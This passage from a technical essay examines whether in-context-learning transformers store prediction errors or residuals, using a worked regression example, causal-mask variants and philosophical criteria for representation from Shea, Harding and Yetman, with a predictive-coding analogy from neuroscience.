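The formula suggests why. The signed error is the difference between the verb's preference and the structure of the sentence, so any vector that encodes both linearly also encodes the error, just as a linear probe can recover the residual from a token that contains both the label and the prediction. In the earlier layers, the structure was decodable and edits to the verb's preference had an effect, but edits to the error had no significant effect. In the later layers, an edit to the error may work mainly by changing the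 encoded structure. Zhou and colleagues say that structural information partly dominates their error variable, and they urge caution about these results. They also note that they recorded only at the verb, before the model has seen the words that determine the structure, and that an error might appear later in the sentence.

The experiment closest to the dependence test in language models is by Dong and colleagues. In prompts made of pairs such as "hot → cold", they changed one example at a time and measured how much the activations at the final arrow moved. But the model must produce its answer at that token, so the activations there would depend on every example whether the model stored errors or folded them. The relevant tokens are the answers in the examples, and for these Dong and colleagues report maps of which tokens influence which. In layer 10 each answer token draws mainly on its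 own pair, and in layer 12 the final arrow draws on all the answers. A stored error would require answer tokens to draw on the answers of other examples, which is not the main pattern in either map. Two layers are too few to rule this out, and the influence could be weak. In the worked example, changing the first label by 1 moves the third slot by only 0.2.

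## Error, remaining target or training misfit

Suppose the tests indicate that the example slots store −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 after layer one, and that layer two reads these numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues call them transformed targets. The more natural name, "errors", is ambiguous, because a label minus a prediction can measure either how poorly the model fits an example it has already used or how wrong a forecast was.

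### A label with part of it taken away

The rewritten loss that explains why layers can be stacked also implies that a slot holds the remaining target. In von Oswald and colleagues' equation, "data, and not weights, are updated", so each step subtracts from each label the part it has just accounted for, and the next step fits what is left.

In the running example, layer two in effect receives a new regression problem with the pairs (1, −0.1), (1, 0.9) and (2, 1.8). A weight of 0 has a loss of 0.68 on these pairs, the same as a weight of 1.1 on the original pairs. The best weight for the new problem is 0.733, and adding the 1.1 from layer one gives the least-squares weight for the original problem, 1.833. Layer two moves the weight from 0 to 0.44 on the new problem without needing a record of the 1.1.

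Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, call it unnatural to treat the label as changing from layer to layer, since machine learning normally updates the weights or the predictions and keeps the true label fixed. They instead define the prediction at each layer as the original label minus the slot, so the slot holds the difference between label and prediction. This renames the slot's contents but leaves von Oswald and colleagues' algebra unchanged.

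Boosting, a standard statistical method, suggests that the names "error" and "remaining target" are compatible. It builds a predictor in stages, often from small decision trees. For squared error, each new stage is fitted to the residual, which is both the error of the earlier stages and the target of the new one. If each stage is one gradient step instead of a tree, boosting on the running example produces stages that contribute 3.3 and 1.32 to the query's prediction, the same as the two layers.

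### Whether the network treats them differently

The case for "remaining target" is that layer two handles the slots just as layer one handled the labels. A one-layer network given a fresh prompt with the labels −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8 outputs 1.32, the same amount layer two adds in the larger network. Nothing in the network distinguishes a leftover of −0.1 from an original label of −0.1. The network also no longer holds the original label, so there is nothing to compare the leftover with that would make it an error.

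The −0.1 is also the best argument for "error". The first example has the label 1 and the model predicts 1.1, so the prediction has overshot and no part of the label remains to be fitted. An error can have either sign. The slot values also correct the weight, as an error signal should. If layer one took a step twice as large, the weight would reach 2.2 and the slots would hold −1.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Layer two would then reduce the weight to 1.98, closer to the least-squares value.

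But the target reading leads to the same correction, because fitting labels of −1.2, −0.2 and −0.4 requires a negative weight. For this network and squared error, no experiment can favour one name over the other, since von Oswald and colleagues' equation is an identity. The names differ in whether they describe the number by what earlier layers did or by what later layers will do with it.

Other networks do separate the two:

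- Akyürek and colleagues' construction writes the error into its own coordinate and leaves the label as it was. The target has not changed, so only "error" fits.
- In logistic regression, a change in the weights has no equivalent change in the labels, because the predicted probability is not linear in the weights, and the leftover is not a possible label for the same task.
- Lai and colleagues' attention layer clips its errors but not its value vectors. A component of 3.4 counts as 1 if it is an error and as 3.4 if it is a target.

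"Remaining target" is a fair description of the networks that overwrite their labels under squared error, but it is wrong for most of the others. "Error" covers all of them if it just means a label minus a prediction.

### A misfit on examples already used

People often use "prediction error" only when the prediction came before the outcome, as a weather forecast does. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) includes this order in its definition of an online learner. The learner predicts from its current state and the new input, then updates its state using the revealed feedback.

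The stored residuals arise in a different order. In the usual set-up, as in *Context Collapse* (2026), every example attends to every example, including itself, and the labels are in the prompt from the start. The weight 1.1 therefore already depends on each example's own label when layer one subtracts the prediction from that label. The result is a training misfit, a measure of how badly a model fits the data it was fitted to.

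One can see how much this matters by leaving out each example in turn, taking one gradient step on the other two, and comparing the prediction with the omitted label.

| | Example (1, 1) | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training misfit, in the slot after layer one | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Error when the example is left out | 0 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The gap is s times the squared input times the label, so it is largest for the third example, which has the largest input. The other two examples alone would have predicted the first label exactly, but the first example's slot shows an overshoot because its own label contributed to the prediction.

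The misfit can reach zero without giving any information about future predictions. With only the example (1, 1), enough gradient steps bring the weight to 1 and the misfit to zero. The model then predicts 1 for the next example, whose label is 2. In higher dimensions, gradient descent also brings the misfit to zero whenever there are no more examples than input dimensions and the inputs are linearly independent, even if the labels are pure noise.

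Some constructions described earlier do compute forecast errors. The delta rule and Akyürek and colleagues' network process the examples one at a time, so each error compares a label with a prediction made without using that label. An ordinary attention layer updates all tokens at once and needs a mask to impose such an order.

### What a causal mask changes

The usual causal mask lets a token attend to itself and to earlier tokens. A stricter mask excludes the token itself, so each slot of the explicit network holds a forecast error. The first example then has nothing to attend to, so its slot stays at 1. The second receives only the first label, which gives a weight of 0.1 and an error of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The third receives two labels, which give a weight of 0.3, a prediction of 0.6 and an error of 3.4.

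| Each example attends to | Weights behind the three predictions | Slots after layer one | Prediction after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1 | −0.1, 0.9, 1.8 | 4.62 |
| Itself and earlier examples | 0.1, 0.3, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.7, 1.8 | 5.16 |
| Earlier examples only | 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 1.9, 3.4 | 6.21 |

Only the last row contains forecast errors. They nearly match those of Akyürek and colleagues' network, which are 1, 1.9 and 3.42 with the sign reversed. They differ slightly because that network updates the weight with the second example's error, 1.9, while a single attention layer has only the raw label, 2.

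Using the forecast errors makes the network worse because they are larger than the misfits. Layer two adds 0.97 to the weight instead of 0.44, and the prediction overshoots the least-squares answer of 5.5. A third layer would raise the prediction to 8.74. A smaller step size does not fix this, because a token that cannot attend to itself gets no information about whether its own label has been fitted. The first example's slot therefore stays at 1 in every layer and keeps increasing the weight used to predict the second example. The second slot falls by 0.1 per layer, passes zero after 20 layers and keeps falling.

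The middle row avoids this problem, but its slots hold misfits, because each token has used its own label.

### Forecast errors that no slot holds

Ding and colleagues worked out what happens in this middle case as the number of layers grows. Every example's slot goes to zero, so each token's own model ends up fitting its own label exactly. The successive models are related by a simple rule. Each one is the model before it plus

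(yⱼ − w·xⱼ) xⱼ / ‖xⱼ‖²

where w is the weight of the earlier model, which has not used the label yⱼ. The bracket is a forecast error. This is online gradient descent, which learns from one example at a time, with a step just large enough to fit the newest example perfectly.

In the running example, the weight starts at 0 and the first forecast error is 1, so the weight becomes 1. The second error is 2 − 1 = 1, which makes the weight 2. The third is 4 − 4 = 0, so the weight stays at 2. The prediction for the query is therefore 6, while least squares gives 5.5.

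Summing each slot over all the layers and multiplying by s gives the forecast error divided by the squared input. The forecast errors 1, 1 and 0 can be recovered this way, though no slot holds them at any one depth. The third slot starts at 4, then falls to 1.8, 0.56 and −0.11, and its later negative values exactly cancel the positive ones. The third example therefore has no net effect, as it should, because the first two had already predicted it. A probe that examined one layer at a time would find only misfits, although the whole network behaves like a learner driven by forecast errors.

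Each misfit belongs to a different model, so small misfits are weak evidence that the query error is small. Ding and colleagues ran the constructed network on prompts with 40 noiseless examples in 16 dimensions. With full attention among the examples, the example error and the query error shrank together as layers were added. Under the causal mask, the example error shrank just as steadily, but the query error stayed above 0.1, compared with about 5.3 for always predicting zero. Even with unlimited depth, the masked network needed more than 100 examples to bring the query error below 0.01.

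They also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of task. With tied layers, the mean squared error was 0.0086 with full attention and 0.19 with a causal mask. With separate layers, it was 0.0025 with full attention and 0.016 with a causal mask. A causal mask would not make a folded network less accurate, so the higher error is some evidence that the trained causal networks do not fold completely, although the mask could also make training harder for unrelated reasons.

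### Sequences in which every element is a label

Language models face a slightly different task, in which each element of a sequence is the outcome of one forecast and the input to the next. Sander and Peyré (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, constructed a causal transformer for sequences of this kind, where an unknown function maps each element to the next and differs between sequences. Their tokens contain the current element, the one before it and a running forecast of the one to come. Each layer changes token t's forecast u by

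uₜ ← uₜ − η [ Σ k(xₜ, xᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) + k(xₜ, xₜ) uₜ ]

where the sum runs over the earlier positions i < t and k is a kernel. The bracket (uᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) is a forecast error with its sign reversed. The last term has no outcome in it, because the next element is still unknown, and it pulls the current forecast towards zero.

The stream contains forecasts and outcomes but not their difference. The forecast uᵢ is in one token and the outcome xᵢ₊₁ is in the next, so no token holds both. One attention head collects the forecasts, another collects the outcomes with the opposite sign, and the subtraction happens only when the layer adds the two outputs. The error is strictly transient, since neither head computes it for a single position. A probe trained on one token at a time could therefore miss the error even though every layer uses it.

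The first two examples of the running prompt show how it works, with a third input of 1 as the query. Sander and Peyré's proofs need inputs of equal length, which rules out the original third example. With a step size of 1, the forecasts after two layers are 0, 1 and 2. The forecast errors for the two labels are both 1, the same as in Ding and colleagues' limit. The forecast for the query repeats the last label because the underlying Kaczmarz algorithm solves a set of equations by satisfying one at a time. Least squares would predict 1.5 for two labels of 1 and 2 at the same input.

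The repeated label would be a serious fault with noisy data, but Sander and Peyré consider only sequences without noise. They prove that the forecasts then converge to the true next element if the unknown function is a rotation or reflection, or if the sequence repeats itself. They also trained a six-layer version, starting from the constructed weights. After about 20 elements, the trained model predicted better than the construction with infinitely many layers, so training must have moved it away from the algorithm they built. We don't know whether the trained model still subtracts outcomes from forecasts.

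#### What training finds

When networks learn such tasks without a constructed starting point, there is little evidence for a forecast error. In *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024) studied sequences in which the same matrix multiplies each element to give the next. For tokens that contain two successive elements, and under strong assumptions about the matrices and the attention weights, they proved that the best single layer of linear attention takes one gradient step from zero. That layer therefore uses raw outcomes, which are errors only in the trivial sense of being measured against a forecast of zero. In experiments without those assumptions, gradient descent with more than three steps was far more accurate than a trained linear network with as many layers.

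With one element per token, the best layer works differently. In the case solved exactly, the next element follows from the ratio of the last two, so the layer computes that ratio and multiplies the last element by it. This predicts the next element perfectly without using an error.

In their work on autoregressive models, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the next element of the sequence from each layer of trained networks. The probes improved with depth and sequence length, as one would expect if the layers gradually refine a forecast. Probes for the inputs multiplied by the inverse matrix that least squares needs improved in the same way. Neither the next element nor this product is an error. The prediction losses of three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers also closely matched those of three and seven steps of the paper's folded construction, which needs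 only raw outcomes in its final step.

In the same networks, a misfit can concern the wrong target. After training on sequences, von Oswald and colleagues gave them regression prompts in which inputs and labels alternated. The early layers pair every element with the one after it, so they also pair each label with the next, unrelated input. A prompt with n examples therefore contains n − 1 false pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute a brief rise in the loss at the start of such prompts to these false pairs, and the rise also appears with least squares on the same pairs. If such a network stored residuals, nearly half of them would measure the error in predicting the next input, which is unpredictable.

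A causal network can also avoid computing individual errors. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), the first layer of a constructed transformer averages the products of inputs and labels over all the tokens so far, and a feed-forward step turns the averages into running sums. The tokens also include squared labels and products of inputs. The sums of all three quantities are enough to calculate the total squared misfit of any weight without finding each example's misfit. In the running example, the sums are 21 for squared labels, 11 for input-label products and 6 for squared inputs. For the weight 1.1, they give 21 − 2×1.1×11 + 1.1²×6 = 4.06, which equals the sum of the individual squared misfits, 0.1² + 0.9² + 1.8².

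## What it takes for an error to be represented

A network that calculates its total error from running sums clearly contains information about error, but it would be odd to say that it represents the error on the third example. Measurements can show what a network computes and what its layers read, but not which of these facts make a number a representation of an error.

Machine learning researchers tend to call any activation inside a network a representation. This usage is too broad to help decide whether a network represents an error. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that the word then covers every causal step between input and output. Philosophers of cognitive science usually reserve the word for an internal stand-in for some feature, where the stand-in helps explain how the system deals with that feature.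 They have proposed several conditions for being a stand-in, and whether a residual qualifies depends on which conditions one adopts.

### The criteria

One condition concerns access. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, tied explicitness to processing in constant time. Information is then explicit if a system can get at it in a number of operations that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. A value of 1.8 in the third example's label slot meets this condition. In the raw prompt the same residual is only implicit, because working it out means going through all the examples, however many there are. (Psychologists use the word differently. For them explicit knowledge is what a person can put into words, as Kirsh (2009), in *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*, explains, and that sense has no application to a label slot.)

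In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) argues that a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation directly explains how the system performs its task. The task must be an outcome that the system reaches from many starting points and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised. His simplest example is a toy that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One component, r, correlates with the toy's position, and another, t, with the position of the power source. A third component holds the difference t − r, and the toy moves at a speed proportional to it. This difference represents the distance to the power source, because its correlation with that distance explains why the toy stops in the right place. If one end of the workbench is brighter, the components also correlate with brightness, but Shea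 doesn't count this correlation because it helps explain the stopping only insofar as brightness correlates with position.

Other accounts, including Ruth Millikan's, emphasise a consumer, a part of the system that takes the representation and acts on it. A standard example is honeybees that watch another bee dance and then fly to the food. The dance is about a certain place because the bees are disposed to fly there, so they needn't understand it. Shea doesn't require a consumer and looks instead at how the whole system uses its components.

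Most philosophers also expect that a representation can be wrong. On Shea's view, misrepresentation explains failure. In a reply to critics, he mentions patients with delusions, whose lives go badly partly because they radically misrepresent the world. He expects a wrong value to cause errors in later processing that fit its content, and to leave earlier processing unaffected. Yetman is more cautious about building success into the definition, since someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

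Harding and Yetman apply conditions like these to neural networks. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* requires that activations carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding also proposes tests for these conditions. If a probe can predict the property on unseen inputs, the activations carry the information. To show that the system uses it, a researcher reduces the information in the activations, leaves them otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a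 causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

The table applies these criteria to the running example. The first two columns show the explicit network with two layers and with one layer. In the one-layer network, nothing reads the residuals. Bai and colleagues' network illustrates the transient case.

| Criterion | Stored and read | Stored but unread | Transient | Folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
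| Available without further computation (Kirsh) | yes | yes | depends on what counts as one operation | depends on what counts as one operation |
| Carries information that the system exploits (Shea) | yes | no | yes | no, though the labels correlate with the residuals |
| Has a consumer | yes, the next layer | no | yes, if the rest of the same layer counts | no |
| Can be wrong | yes, but rarely in normal running | only for an outside observer | yes | no |
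| Information, use and misrepresentation (Harding) | all three | information only | all three, inside the layer | information, in some versions |
| Yetman's four conditions | met | information only | met | depends on what counts as behaviour related to the error |

### The disputed cells

Kirsh's criterion doesn't require anything to read the residuals, so unread residuals pass it. That is acceptable if the criterion only tests whether information is ready for use. Its results for the transient and folded networks are a more serious problem, because they depend on what counts as one operation. If a whole attention layer counts, then even the untouched prompt makes the first-step residuals explicit, since one layer can compute them for any number of examples. If the operation is a linear readout from a single token, the folded network that keeps a running prediction passes, because each example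 token holds both the label and the prediction. Bai and colleagues' network fails, because its tokens hold the weight and the input separately and a linear readout cannot multiply the two. The criterion then counts residuals as explicit in a network that never uses them, but not in one that uses them in every gradient step.

The folded network does not represent the residuals by Shea's criterion, which requires that information about them directly explain how the network gets its answer. The network uses the raw labels, which have a correlation of 0.98 with the residuals after one step across the three examples. But to explain how it gets 4.62, one needs to know only that the slots hold labels and that the attention weights suit the inputs, so the correlation with the residuals is a by-product.

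Whether a transient residual has a consumer depends on where one part of a system ends and the next begins. There is a fairly good case for counting the rest of the layer as a consumer. The 0.9 in a value vector is a separate number that the value matrix produces and the weighted sum then uses. According to *Predictive coding IV* (Sprevak, 2021), a physical system implements an algorithm only if its physical states correspond to the algorithm's intermediate states as well as its inputs and outputs. This condition doesn't require the states to last for any particular length of time.

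Some networks with transient errors still do not represent them. In Sander and Peyré's construction, no state corresponds to the error at any one position. In a delta-rule layer, whether the error is represented depends on how the programmer ordered the arithmetic. One program computes v − Sk, while another multiplies out the brackets and never computes it. Rewriting the code can therefore add or remove a representation without changing any weights, because the two programs have different intermediate numbers. A hardware fault that corrupts v − Sk in the first has no counterpart in the second.

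Cheng and colleagues' identity shows that, with the right mask, an example's slot in the stored case always equals its label minus the network's prediction, whatever the weights. The slot therefore cannot be wrong in normal running. It can still meet Harding's condition, which requires only that error be possible "at least in principle". Suppose a fault in layer one leaves the first example's slot at 0 instead of −0.1. Layer two then raises the weight by 0.45 instead of 0.44, and the output is 4.65. The error affects only later computation, in the direction a residual of 0 would imply.

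A causal mask gives a natural example of misrepresentation. If layer two's use of the slots determines what they should hold, then the mask causes a mistake by leaving 0.9 in the first slot instead of −0.1. But these mistakes bring the final prediction closer to least squares. Harding allows for this, claiming only that misrepresentation will typically make performance worse.

#### How blunt a test of use can be

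Harding finds use hard to test mainly because nobody knows how the later part of a network decodes a property. The test therefore requires an intervention that reduces the information available to every plausible probe. Harding notes that the test would be easier if the later part consisted of a probe followed by further computation. A linear-attention network has this structure, because the value matrix reads the label slot and the rest of the layer computes with the result.

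Setting the examples' label slots to zero between the layers lowers the explicit network's output from 4.62 to 3.3, because layer two has nothing to add. The same intervention also lowers the output of the folded network with the running prediction to exactly 3.3, but there it removes the labels. Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged is supposed to exclude such cases, but it is hard to satisfy because removing the decodable residual from the folded network disturbs the label or the prediction. Wiping the examples' predictions in that network also prevents a probe from recovering the exact residuals, yet the output stays at 4.62. The test therefore gives the right result only if the researcher has an independent reason for choosing one intervention over the other.

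Harding's definitions also assume that the property takes one of a finite set of values, as part of speech does. Residuals are continuous, so one would have to sort them into bins. The most useful bins are probably positive and negative, because no raw label in the prompt could supply a negative residual on a positive label, like the first example's −0.1.

### Why not count a folded error?

This requirement may seem too strict about where the error is located. The folded network responds to every label on every prompt exactly as an error-correcting network does. An observer who says that the fit was still 1.8 short on the third example after one step, and that the second step made up part of the difference, will never make a false prediction about the output. Brains spread information over many cells, which suggests that an error need not be one number in one place. Daniel Dennett gives a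 similar example of a chess program whose rival designer said that it thinks it should get its queen out early. No such goal occurs anywhere in the program, but the description is useful to anyone who has to play against it.

Yetman's conditions may allow this view, depending on what counts as "behaviour related to the feature". If it is enough to move the prediction by the amount the errors determine, then the folded network's behaviour is error-related and robust. The defender would still need an internal state that carries information about the errors, and could propose the labels together with the attention weights.

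The explicit and folded networks are a problem for this proposal because they have identical outputs, so a notion of representation based only on outputs has to treat them alike. It would also have to include a look-up table that listed the right answer for every prompt. Shea points out that an input-output mapping doesn't determine a system's internal processing, but that there is still a fact about which algorithm the system uses. One can make a folded version of his toy in which t drives the motor forwards and r drives it backwards, each in proportion to its size. The toy moves just as before, but t and r now combine only at the wheels, and no component holds their difference.

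A worse problem is that the outputs do not determine which errors the folded network is supposed to have. Suppose gradient descent takes a first step with s = 0.2 and a second with s = 0.05, and at the second step also undoes a quarter of the first change. For every prompt, in any number of dimensions, its final prediction equals that of two ordinary steps with s = 0.1. In the running example the weight goes to 2.2 and then to 2.2 − 0.11 − 0.55 = 1.54, the same final weight as in the ordinary procedure. But the residuals after the first step are −1.2, −0.2 and −0.4, whereas the ordinary procedure has −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8. On the third example, the folded network's fit could therefore have been 1.8 short or have overshot by 0.4. Nothing in a network that uses its labels once, at the end, favours either answer, while the explicit network has a slot where the residual can be read.

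Shea also argues that real internal vehicles explain how a system's abilities change piecemeal. Suppose a step between the two layers caps the value in each example's label slot at 1, perhaps to protect the fit against outliers. In the explicit network, the residuals become −0.1, 0.9 and 1, and the output drops moderately, to 4.14. A badly fitted example now has less influence, as intended. In the folded network, the same step turns all three labels into 1, and the output drops to 1.68. Protecting the folded network against outliers would require rebuilding it.

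The defender can still use the word "error" for the pattern in the outputs, but would then be claiming only that gradient descent is one of several procedures that reproduce the network's predictions, which is the deflationary view.

### Error units and dendrites

Neuroscientists have a version of this dispute that predates the work on transformers. Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and the mismatch guides both perception and learning. In its classical form, one population of neurons represents the predictions and a separate population, the error units, represents the mismatches.

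Aitchison and Lengyel (2017), in *With or without you*, distinguish predictive coding from Bayesian inference, the combination of evidence with prior expectations according to the rules of probability. They argue that predictive coding is an algorithmic motif that can serve several computational goals, and that a brain could achieve one of those goals, Bayesian inference, with predictive coding or with various other representations. Similarly, a regression transformer could compute a least-squares solution with or without storing residuals. Good answers are evidence that it reaches that solution, but they provide very little evidence about whether it stores residuals.

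Even if the brain computes prediction errors, it may not have error units. Mikulasch, Rudelt and colleagues (2022), in *Dendritic predictive coding*, call the experimental evidence for such units inconclusive and propose that neurons compute the errors in their dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. They show that their proposal is mathematically equivalent to the classical scheme.

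The numbers from the running example illustrate the equivalence if we leave out the signals from higher areas. One prediction neuron has activity 1.1 and predicts three inputs through connections of strength 1, 1 and 2. The actual values of these inputs are 1, 2 and 4. The neuron's activity corresponds to the fitted weight, and the connection strengths correspond to the example inputs.

- With error units, three other cells hold −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8. Multiplying these by the connection strengths and adding them up gives the neuron a drive of 4.4, which raises its activity.
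- With dendritic errors, three compartments of the neuron receive excitation of 1, 2 and 8 and inhibition of 1.1, 1.1 and 4.4. Their voltages settle at −0.1, 0.9 and 3.6, which are the errors times the connection strengths, and the cell body adds them up to 4.4.
- A neuron that pooled its inputs before subtracting would compare a total excitation of 11 with a total inhibition of 6.6. The drive is again 4.4, but no state corresponds to the error on any single input.

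Mikulasch and colleagues propose the dendritic arrangement, and the pooled one simplifies the same algebra further. Error units resemble residuals in the stream, and dendritic errors resemble residuals that attention computes inside a layer. The pooled neuron is closest to Sander and Peyré's network, which also subtracts after summing.

Errors can be negative, which makes them harder to represent in both neuroscience and machine learning. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so error units would need either separate populations for positive and negative errors or a high baseline rate, which Mikulasch and colleagues consider implausible because cortical neurons fire so little. Bai and colleagues' network needs two heads for the same reason. A dendritic voltage or a label slot can represent errors of either sign.

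In predictive coding, the brain needs individual errors to learn, because each connection changes by the error on its own input times the activity of the prediction neuron. The pooled total of 4.4 cannot supply these errors, because it doesn't show that the third input had the largest one. Error units and dendritic compartments can supply them. In a frozen transformer, no connection changes during the forward pass, so a residual is used only to correct later predictions, which requires only a sum over the examples. This makes it less surprising that so many constructions work without storing individual errors, and it is a reason to be careful in arguing from brains to transformers.

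Responses to surprise are weak evidence that an error is represented in either case. Activity that rises after an unexpected stimulus is a hallmark of predictive processing, but the dendritic model can explain it without error units. The survey *Predictive Coding with Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks trained to optimise their energy use that developed predictive coding as a by-product, predicting expected stimuli and responding differently to unexpected ones. Demircan and colleagues found a feature in Llama that jumps when the rules of a game change, but this jump is also weak evidence without the support of their edits.

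### What an error signal is about

Scientists broadly agree on one error signal in biology. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an unexpected reward arrives and less when an expected one does not. Their firing tracks the reward prediction error, the difference between the received and expected reward.

Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that these signals represent other representations. To meet his test, the content of the other representation has to be part of the conditions under which the signal is correct. For example, the remark that a dot-matrix printer produced a price tag concerns only the tag's form, while the remark that the price is lower than last week concerns its content. A reward prediction error is like the remark about the price, since it is correct only if the agent's expected reward differs from the actual feedback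 by the amount it signals. Shea holds that the signal is also an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion to that difference.

The explicit network fits this description poorly. After layer one, the third slot holds the residual, 1.8, but no component holds the prediction of 2.2 that the residual is supposed to be about. The query's slot holds a prediction, but for a different input. On a strict reading of Shea's test, the residual seems to be a first-order quantity, the part of the label still to be fitted, which is consistent with calling it a remaining target.

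Bai and colleagues' network and Huang and colleagues' network, which recompute their errors, do better because both keep a weight estimate. Each score compares a label with the current estimate's prediction, and the layer then revises the estimate in proportion to the difference, as Shea says a reward prediction error instructs. Akyürek and colleagues' construction satisfies both demands, since it writes the weights, the prediction and the error into separate coordinates. Storing the error in the stream is neither necessary nor sufficient for an error signal in Shea's sense, so a search for such signals should begin by looking for the estimate that the error would correct.

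### Claims that a frozen model has prediction errors

During training, a program outside the network compares each predicted token with the actual one and adjusts the weights. People who say that a frozen language model has prediction errors may be thinking of this comparison, which stops once the weights are frozen. A frozen model still receives the actual next token one position later, so it could compare that token with its prediction. Determining whether it does requires examining its activations, because neither the training loss nor the quality of its answers is enough to tell.

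The small tied networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained come closest to meeting every criterion. Their training task was regression, so there is little doubt about which task the stored residuals help to explain. The task is less clear for language models. Shea's account requires a task that some process has stabilised, and Harding notes that it's uncertain whether in-context learning counts as such a process. If the only stabilised task is predicting text, a residual on a regression example in the prompt represents an error only to the extent that it helps predict text.

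Demircan and colleagues' results in Llama satisfy Harding's first two conditions reasonably well, since the feature correlates with the temporal-difference error and removing it makes the model's choices worse. Their procedure resembles a brain-imaging method that Shea describes, in which researchers fit several candidate algorithms to a subject's choices, look for brain areas whose activity follows the quantities each algorithm requires, and compare the candidates. The comparison provides most of the evidence. Without a comparison against a signal that tracks only rewards, "error" is only the likelier reading of the Llama feature. Testing Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, would require raising the feature by a known amount.

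In Zhou and colleagues' case of structural priming, the error was decodable, but the unedited activations pushed the model's preferences opposite to the way an error would. Yetman requires that a system use information in a way that fits its content, as when someone uses a map to find their way rather than to soak up spilled milk. By that standard, the late layers of these models use the activations, but probably not as an error.

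The criteria matter less to someone who only wants to monitor a model. A residual that no later layer uses fails nearly all of them, but a probe can read it as easily as one that the next layer uses, and an observer can learn from it exactly how badly the model fits each example. The observer can't expect to change the model's answer by editing it.

Meeting the criteria would also show less than the phrase "has prediction errors" suggests to many readers. Yetman and Harding both discuss states of components, not the beliefs of a whole person, and Yetman leaves open whether such states amount to thoughts, beliefs or understanding. The −0.1 in the first example's slot may well represent an overshoot, but that wouldn't show that the model has noticed a mistake.
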